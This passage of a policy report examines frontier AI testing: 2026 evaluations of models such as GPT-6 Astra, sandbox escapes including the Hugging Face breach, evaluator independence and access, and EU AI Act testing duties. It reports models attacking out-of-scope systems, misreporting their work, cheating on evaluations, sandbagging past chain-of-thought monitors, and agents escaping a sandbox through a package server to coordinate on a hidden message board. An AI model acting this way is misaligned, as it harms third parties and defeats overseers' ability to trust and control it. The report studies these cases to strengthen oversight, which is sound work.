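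| An off-limits system holds the answer | Mounting a substantial attack on that system | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board contains improper instructions | Following them | 52% | 0% |
| Office work with ambiguous instructions | Causing harm such as an unauthorised purchase or data leak | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI also tested for deception. In coding tasks chosen to elicit it, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra, for instance by claiming to have checked something it had not.

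Situations like these are rare in ordinary work, so OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks its staff had given its coding system. Each model produced a new final turn, while another AI model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a difference too large to put down to chance. In one flagged run, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret access key and used it to read Slack messages without permission. Astra still searched for passwords and keys more often than its predecessor did.

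### The simulated supply-chain attack

When UK AISI published its first trends report in December 2025, none of the models it had tested had shown harmful spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. In 2026, models launched supply-chain attacks on real open-source projects during tests. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker puts malicious code into software that other people will install. One of these cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and happened while UK AISI was testing it. UK AISI used the cases to design a new test, which it ran on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release.

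UK AISI gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could reach, so it could not affect any real system. UK AISI had also switched off the classifiers that should block cyberattacks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the challenge in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

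Unclear instructions explain some of this behaviour. In a separate count in OpenAI's system card, published before UK AISI's results, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A company could therefore prevent many such attacks, but not all, by writing clearer instructions.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither of the older models did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A safeguard that depends on the model asking first will fail if the model treats any answer as approval.

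These results are hard to reconcile with the zeros in OpenAI's table. Astra never attacked the honeypot, but it attacked simulated open-source projects in more than a quarter of UK AISI's runs. OpenAI cautions that its honeypot test covered two planted services in unusually difficult challenges. A model can learn to respect one kind of boundary and still cross another that its developer did not think to test.

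OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse in the company's own tests. It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, so in late September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release it had planned for October. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Reuters also reported it. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* linked the decision to concern that existing protections might not be enough for newer models. The tests that delayed the launch measured the model's conduct, and OpenAI had already released a model with Critical cyber abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November.

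### When cheating changes the score

Misconduct can also distort tests of ability. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds the answer in a file that should have been hidden, the testers have to decide whether to count the run as a success or a failure, or throw it out.

METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. To estimate a time horizon, METR runs a model on tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the task length at which it would succeed half the time. Counting cheating as failure rather than success lowers the success rate on long tasks, which shortens the estimate.

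That is a 24-fold difference, or roughly a year and a half of progress if time horizons double about every four months. METR did not consider the figures robust, and it regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

Counting a run as a success when the model cheated may overstate its skill, because the model has not shown that it can do the task as intended. But some cheats require difficult hacking, and counting them as failures would make a dangerous model look weak. Testers can make this choice visible by reporting the estimate under each rule and the number of runs in which the model cheated.

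### Models that recognise a test

Testers detect evaluation awareness mainly by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In OpenAI's replay of staff tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research found much higher rates when it tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra recognised the test in 50.6% of samples. At the next setting down, the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5.

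In a simulated research task run by Apollo, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developer intends, because Astra had recognised the tests too often and Apollo had only three days to examine it.

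Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In UK AISI's supply-chain test, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it was right that its surroundings were simulated, it might never attack a real project. Relying on that would be risky, because other developers' models have wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before acting outside their limits.

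OpenAI tried to account for models suspecting that they were being tested by excluding every replayed task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This check is useful, but it misses tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing that down.

Models are getting better at working without writing their reasoning down. UK AISI estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra could solve competition maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Astra also followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding no suspicious reasoning in Astra's chain of thought is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was for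 older models.

Testers can make their simulations more realistic. When OpenAI asked a model to tell Astra's replayed runs from the originals, the model mistook the replay for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. In its November paper, Anthropic suggests another approach, which is to change one feature of a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Testers could use this to check whether a model behaves better when its surroundings look more like a test.

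### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could fail it on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To check whether Astra could do this without being caught, OpenAI told it to underperform on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when given this instruction. If a safety framework had set its threshold at 75%, either model could have deliberately dropped below it.

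When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read their chain of thought caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

These experiments show that Astra can sandbag when told to, but not that it does so on its own. When OpenAI told it to underperform and mentioned the monitor, but did not ask it to hide anything, it did not try to disguise its reasoning. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary text, which would limit what it could hide. A LessWrong essay, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, calls that and other reassuring claims in the system card unjustified. The disagreement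 is about how much testers can conclude from failing to find an ability, a problem they also face when testing for cyberattack and weapons capabilities.

### Whether tests of behaviour can support what laws ask for

Some researchers think this difficulty undermines the use of such tests in law. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape human control. But testers mostly see what a model does, and a model that hides an objective during testing would leave the same record as one that never had one.

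Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If a model with such an objective would always pass the test, a pass leaves the chance at 10%. If it would fail one time in ten, a pass lowers the chance to about 9%, and twenty independent passes lower it to about 1%. More testing therefore helps only if a model with a hidden objective would sometimes fail. If it recognised all twenty tests, it would pass them all, and the regulator's estimate should stay at 10%.

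Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, policies and other instruments, comparing the model access that each one's safety claims would require with the access outside testers usually get. They examined seven in detail and found that required and usual access did not fully match in any of them. They judged that special access arrangements could close the gap for the EU AI Act's duties on the most capable models, but that current, widely used tools could not close it for California's SB 53.

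This argument assumes that the laws demand proof that a model is safe. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company may be able to comply through documents and internal reviews. Their findings therefore give more reason to doubt that compliance proves a model safe than to doubt that companies can comply. They also accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a particular ability or treats demographic groups differently.

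To examine hidden objectives, Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical tool that looks for patterns in the model's internal activity associated with, for example, deception. In a study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. That is impressive in an experiment, but most flags could be false in ordinary use. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99 of every 100 flags would be false. Seth and Sankarapu do not think such methods can settle the matter alone yet. They propose starting with voluntary pre-deployment access and limiting how much weight legal texts give to tests of behaviour.

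The main reply to their argument is that a developer can combine several kinds of evidence. Its safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a particular use, can draw on tests, monitoring and limits on what the model can reach. OpenAI's experiments give this approach some support. When the company told Astra to attack the honeypot and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, that monitor missed some of the attacks, but a monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every one.

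Combining evidence helps most when the different kinds fail for different reasons. Evaluation awareness can affect several kinds of evidence at once, because a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could pass the developer's tests, the replayed tasks and an outside evaluator's red-teaming. Isolation and records of what the model does in real use do not depend on its good behaviour in the same way, but UK AISI warns that isolation and monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. A law can reasonably require a developer to report the number of runs in which a model broke its limits under stated conditions. If it required the developer to declare that the model had no hidden objectives, nobody could yet check the declaration.

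## Who does the testing, with what access, and how tests are contained

Developers know more about their models than anyone else but also gain the most from a reassuring result. Outside testers have less to gain, though they depend on the developer for access and sometimes for permission to publish. The table compares the main kinds of tester.

| Tester | What it can usually see | Who pays | What it may publish | Conflict of interest |
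|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything | The developer | Whatever it chooses, above any legal minimum | It wants to launch the model |
| A commercial firm, such as Faculty | What the contract allows | Usually the developer | What the contract allows | It wants more work from the developer |
| A non-profit, such as METR | Anything from queries to internal records | Its own funders | Its conclusions, often after the developer has reviewed them | It needs the developer to invite it back |
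| A government institute, such as UK AISI | Models before release, sometimes without safeguards | Taxpayers | Its findings, unless they are sensitive or classified | It needs developers' cooperation, and its government may want their investment |

A developer can test throughout training, while it can still fix what it finds. It can also report its results frankly, as when OpenAI admitted that it would probably miss covert sandbagging by Astra. But readers can't tell what the company left out of its reports.

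Commercial ties can weaken a paid firm's independence. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside tester that works inside the company, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

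METR has its own funding and says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It still worked under a non-disclosure agreement when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR (2026) said that it had changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

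Such an evaluator can still disagree with a developer in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the automated AI research section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR thought the survey's sample size and framing made it weak evidence about overall risk.

Government testers don't have to sell their services, but they can lack outside scrutiny. Under the US order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres don't rely on developers' money because their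 contracts restrict outside work. The paper acknowledges that adding another assessor would take more time and resources.

### What each level of access lets a tester establish

With the lowest level of access, a tester can only send queries and read the answers, as a customer does. This is enough to prove that the product can give a dangerous answer.

Testers with access to a version without safeguards can tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it, which is impossible with the public product alone. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version without safeguards. Testers with both versions can also compare them to see how much protection the safeguards add. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates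 for launch. Early checkpoints give testers more time, and they can then check whether their results still hold for the final candidates.

Reasoning traces can reveal that a model cheated or suspected it was being tested. METR had access to Sol's raw chain of thought and found substantial reasoning about the test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the misconduct and would probably have noticed something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection, and no traditional pre-deployment test could determine whether it had.

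To investigate that, a tester needs internal records, such as monitoring logs, incident reports and training data. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic supplied existing internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. Such records let an outsider check whether a company's evidence supports its claims and whether a problem seen in a test has also occurred in real use.

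METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the AI agents working inside those companies. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents operate outside the company's control, but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR could not have reached that conclusion by querying public models alone, because it depended on what the agents could access inside each company and how closely staff monitored them.

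A tester with access to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can train the model further to bring out hidden abilities or examine its internal activity with tools such as linear probes. Testers still need internal documents to learn how staff responded to a warning, because the weights contain no record of it.

Evaluators with staff-like access on the premises can look for evidence the company did not think to offer. They can follow a lead from a training log to the engineer who worked on it, and check whether the company follows its safety framework. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

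### What became of the September promises

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Both promises were voluntary, unlike the audits that Illinois will require.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what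 they cover.

Few evaluators have those terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and an evaluator in the lowest tier carries out a narrow investigation and needs approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two other sections of the August report, continuing work it had begun before the September pledge.

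OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has the longest engagement. Six of its staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says its right to publicly explain the limits of its work is essential. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo had not said when the pilot would begin.

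The other three have different tasks:

- METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.
- Transluce, a research laboratory, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, which develops tools for studying the inside of a model, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

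These terms give assessors much less access than an employee has. Von Arx pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone OpenAI has not approved in advance. Apollo can publish what an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

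OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is a serious gap, because staff-like access is most useful for checking those practices. On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to require independent auditors with employee-like access, The National reported. Until a law requires this, each company can decide what its own promise requires.

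### How many days testers get

Testers often get much less time than they need. The table gives several recent and planned engagements, with weeks and months converted to days.

| Evaluator | Subject | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra before release | 3 days |
| METR and Redwood Research | The Hugging Face incident | 6 days on site |
| METR | Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents | 21 days |
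| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents | 21 days |
| Transluce | OpenAI's alignment tests | About 42 days, planned |
| Apollo Research | Subversion by OpenAI's models | About 120 days, planned |

Three days is very little time to test a model that can work for many hours on one task. At Astra's median time on the Zero Energy range, which Apollo did not run, a tester with three days could not have finished two runs in sequence. Running many copies at once would give more results, but a team that found a fault in its set-up on the second day would have no time to start again.

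Short visits also change how investigators work. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially gave them two days on site and later invited them back. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

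More time seems to help testers. In each of the 21-day exercises, one or two people found several new vulnerabilities in the systems a company used to monitor its own agents.

### When the test does the damage

If a model escapes the test environment during a hacking test, it may reach real organisations without its usual safeguards. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, the testing firm Irregular and UK AISI all had cases of models acting outside a test's limits.

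The Hugging Face incident began with ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet and the rest of the company. Agents could install approved software packages from an internal server called Artifactory, which many of them accessed with the same login. They got out of the sandbox through this server.

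The warning signs began two months earlier, in May, when agents in training had tasks that depended on files they could not reach. One left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Others found such notes and added their own, creating a message board. On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw that gave them administrator access. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced it to the evaluation but decided not to stop the run, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported.

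OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July after the agents' activity crashed it. The company blocked the known flaws and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had rebuilt the message board by writing messages as folder names, and had reached the internet through another flaw. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. They used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production workers, which process datasets, and to download four private code repositories.

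On 20 July, a week after the break-in and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. It attributes the attack to reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended, and says the agents were looking for solutions to the evaluation. METR (2026) and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents communicated on the message board, and thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the scoring worked.

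OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from the research environment and initially blocked all of that environment's outgoing network access. It also required a stronger kind of sandbox, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model behind most of the attack. Its longer-term plans include more monitoring of agents' reasoning and a central process for responding to incidents.

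The outside investigation covered only part of this history. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the May notes and the June alert were outside the investigation's scope. Redwood Research adds that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that verifying its claims was not part of their task. OpenAI disclosed the earlier warnings itself, but the public has to rely mostly on the company's account of why nobody acted on them.

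Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. The test environments should have had no internet access, but configuration errors left them connected. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). METR began an investigation.

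Irregular made a similar mistake while testing OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag challenges. It told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. OpenAI (2026) explains that the fictional target in one challenge had the same name as a real website, and that a model used the open connection to break into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the simulation. Irregular paused the tests, added safeguards and began a white paper on containment. The firm, which was also involved in cases at Meta and Google, told OpenAI about related incidents with other laboratories in the same environment.

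In 122 runs, UK AISI deliberately gave models live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and told them to attack three connected simulated networks. It named several systems that were off limits but did not explain what the models were allowed to do on the internet. The institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed online, and registered accounts with outside internet services. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet, though OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted it.

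UK AISI stopped the related evaluations and isolated the machines. OpenAI announced a review of its external testing, including when to allow internet access or weaker safeguards, how to monitor tests and when to stop them.

### Isolation makes a test safer and less realistic

Cutting off the internet would have prevented the UK AISI incident, but it would also have removed the tools a real attacker could download. A model may therefore look weaker in a sealed test than it would be if an attacker used it. It may also recognise more easily that it is being tested.

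Testers can supply approved software from an internal server, but OpenAI's agents escaped through such a server. Testers can also simulate the internet, as UK AISI did in its later supply-chain test of Astra, though a model may recognize the simulation.

Another option is to leave some safeguards on during testing. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when it ran them with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Such a test is much safer, but it measures the product rather than the model's underlying ability.

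Wider outside testing also means more organisations must protect sensitive access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained no sensitive information. An evaluator that receives models without safeguards needs strong isolation, close monitoring and someone authorised to stop a run. UK AISI contained its July incident within about an hour of detecting it, but by then the evaluation had been running for three days.

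## Laws that oblige developers to test: the European Union and South Korea

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, and the European Commission can fine a company that does not. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires developers of very large AI systems to assess their risks but does not mention adversarial testing. Under both laws, developers carry out the required tests or assessments themselves, and officials mostly see written results.

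### Which models the EU covers

The AI Act applies to companies outside Europe if they place a model on the EU market, as the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission's working definition of a general-purpose model is one that can generate language and used more than 10^23 FLOP in training. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The duty to test starts at a hundred times as much compute, because the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP.

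A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that particular characteristics make its model safe, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. But it can't wait until launch to raise the matter, because it must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers can estimate compute before a training run, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, should learn of a new frontier model during training. The developer does not need the office's permission to continue.

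The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for models already on the market on that date, the European Commission gives developers until August 2027 to comply.

### The duty to evaluate and attack the model

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the central provision. A developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing;
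- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Because this wording doesn't name a particular test, the standard rises as tests improve, without any change to the Act.

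The wording of Article 55 leaves too much open to dispute. It does not set a number of runs, a computing budget or a pass mark, and it does not require an outside evaluator. If a developer tested a model on a dangerous task ten times with a weak scaffold, the Commission would have to show that the state of the art required more, and developers themselves run many of the most advanced tests.

The developer must make its technical documentation available to the authorities, who can check it. An annex to the Act requires the documentation to describe in detail the developer's evaluation strategies and results and, where applicable, its internal or external red-teaming. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of this paperwork, but not for models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*.

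### What the Code of Practice adds

Most of the practical detail is in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, expands Article 55's one sentence on evaluation into something close to a testing procedure.

The chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their models might pose, such as threats to fundamental rights.

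Under the chapter, signatories must use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art, to reduce the chance of understating what a model can do. Testers must match the tools and scaffolding the model is likely to have in use and, where the danger is misuse, the effort a realistic attacker could make, for example with tools, extra computing time or further training. These rules are much more demanding than a bare duty to test, because a developer can't rely on a reassuring result it got by not trying hard. Signatories must also minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging. OpenAI's experiments with Astra suggest that nobody can yet do this reliably, so a signatory could follow the Code carefully and still be deceived.

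Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as testing the model themselves. The chapter allows two exceptions:

- The developer can show that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, for the risk in question.
- The developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to find one. It then has to allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

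The first exception makes sense for a small update, but it depends on the developer's own comparison of the two models. The second could matter more than its drafters intended, because few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks, and every laboratory wants to use them.

Testers should have enough time, information and computing power, and they should have suitable access to the model, which can include the version with the fewest safeguards. As a guide, the chapter treats at least 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, which has signed the Code. This short period shows how far ordinary practice can be from what the Code describes, but it does not show a breach, because the 20-day figure is only indicative and Apollo was not the only outside tester.

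Before launch, the signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report explaining how it assessed the risks, what it found, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must give the report to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. If it is acting in good faith and sends an interim report, it can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore start reading the report after the public has begun using the model.

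The Code also commits signatories to proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, but they define the risk levels themselves in their safety frameworks. The AI Office can question a framework but has no official threshold to compare it with.

### What a company gains by signing

Article 55 lets a signatory rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request. A company that meets such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The Code has a weaker effect. Following it is an accepted way to show compliance, but a signatory that tests badly can still be in breach of the Act.

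A company that does not sign the Code, as Meta chose not to, has the same duties under Article 55. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the Code's and explain the differences, and warns that it may receive more requests for information and access. A non-signatory could, for instance, argue that its internal red team was as good as an outside evaluator. It would be harder to argue that it needed no serious elicitation, since Article 55 itself refers to the state of the art.

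The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

### How the Commission can check a developer's tests

A developer that has done its evaluations, dealt with the risks and prepared its documents can release a model without approval from any EU body. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that a firm that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She seemed to accept that the decision lies with the company.

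The Commission can act before or after the launch, but it has to work through several powers. The first, under Article 91, is to demand documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. According to Mondaq, each request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.

Article 92 lets the AI Office run its own tests on a model after consulting a board of member state representatives. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* gives the two permitted grounds. The office can evaluate a model to check compliance, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient. It can also investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. At the pace of AI development in 2026, the developer could have a newer model by the time the office has gathered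 that information and can begin a compliance test.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can ask for access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The article doesn't mention a version of the model without safeguards, but the quoted phrase looks broad enough to include one. The Commission has adopted a separate regulation, available on EUR-Lex, on how evaluations and fining procedures work.

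If the AI Office's evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request mitigation measures. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. This gives the EU a way to take a dangerous model off its market, though withdrawal would achieve much less for an open-weight model.

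The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request, refuses access for an evaluation, gives misleading information or breaches the duty to test. Before imposing a fine, it must hear the company's side and find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7% that some press reports give for model developers is the ceiling for prohibited practices, such as AI systems that unfairly score people. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* sets out the two scales, which come from different articles of the Act. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for failing to test, rather than the €1.4 billion implied by the 7% figure. The €15 million figure matters only to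 companies with a turnover below €500 million.

### Whether the duties reach testing and internal use

The summer's incidents happened during tests, so it matters whether the Act applies to testing. The New Indian Express reported that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". It also reported a denial from Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, who said the EU can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards against developers "if they experience a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market".

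The Act's text offers considerable support for the lawmakers' position. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before that point.

But other provisions support the Commission's view. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and the duty to notify can begin during training. Signatories to the Code are likewise expected to assess risk throughout a model's life, with lighter evaluations at set points.

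Regnier also addressed only a case in which a test had already gone wrong and affected Europe, while the lawmakers want rules that would make such an accident less likely. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, took a position between the two, saying that developers must have addressed the safety risks by the time a model reaches the market. On that reading, a company that sells a model in Europe has to show that it tested the model, but the law has much less control over how safely the company ran the tests or over models it never released.

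The break-in at Hugging Face did not settle the matter, because it took place about three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

The Act can treat an internally deployed model as being on the market if the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The Act exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that models with systemic risk do not qualify for this exemption.

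Apollo Research goes further, arguing that the Act can apply as soon as a company deploys a system internally, or when staff in the EU use the output of a system that the company runs abroad. It reads Article 2(8) as covering only work done before any deployment, internal or external.

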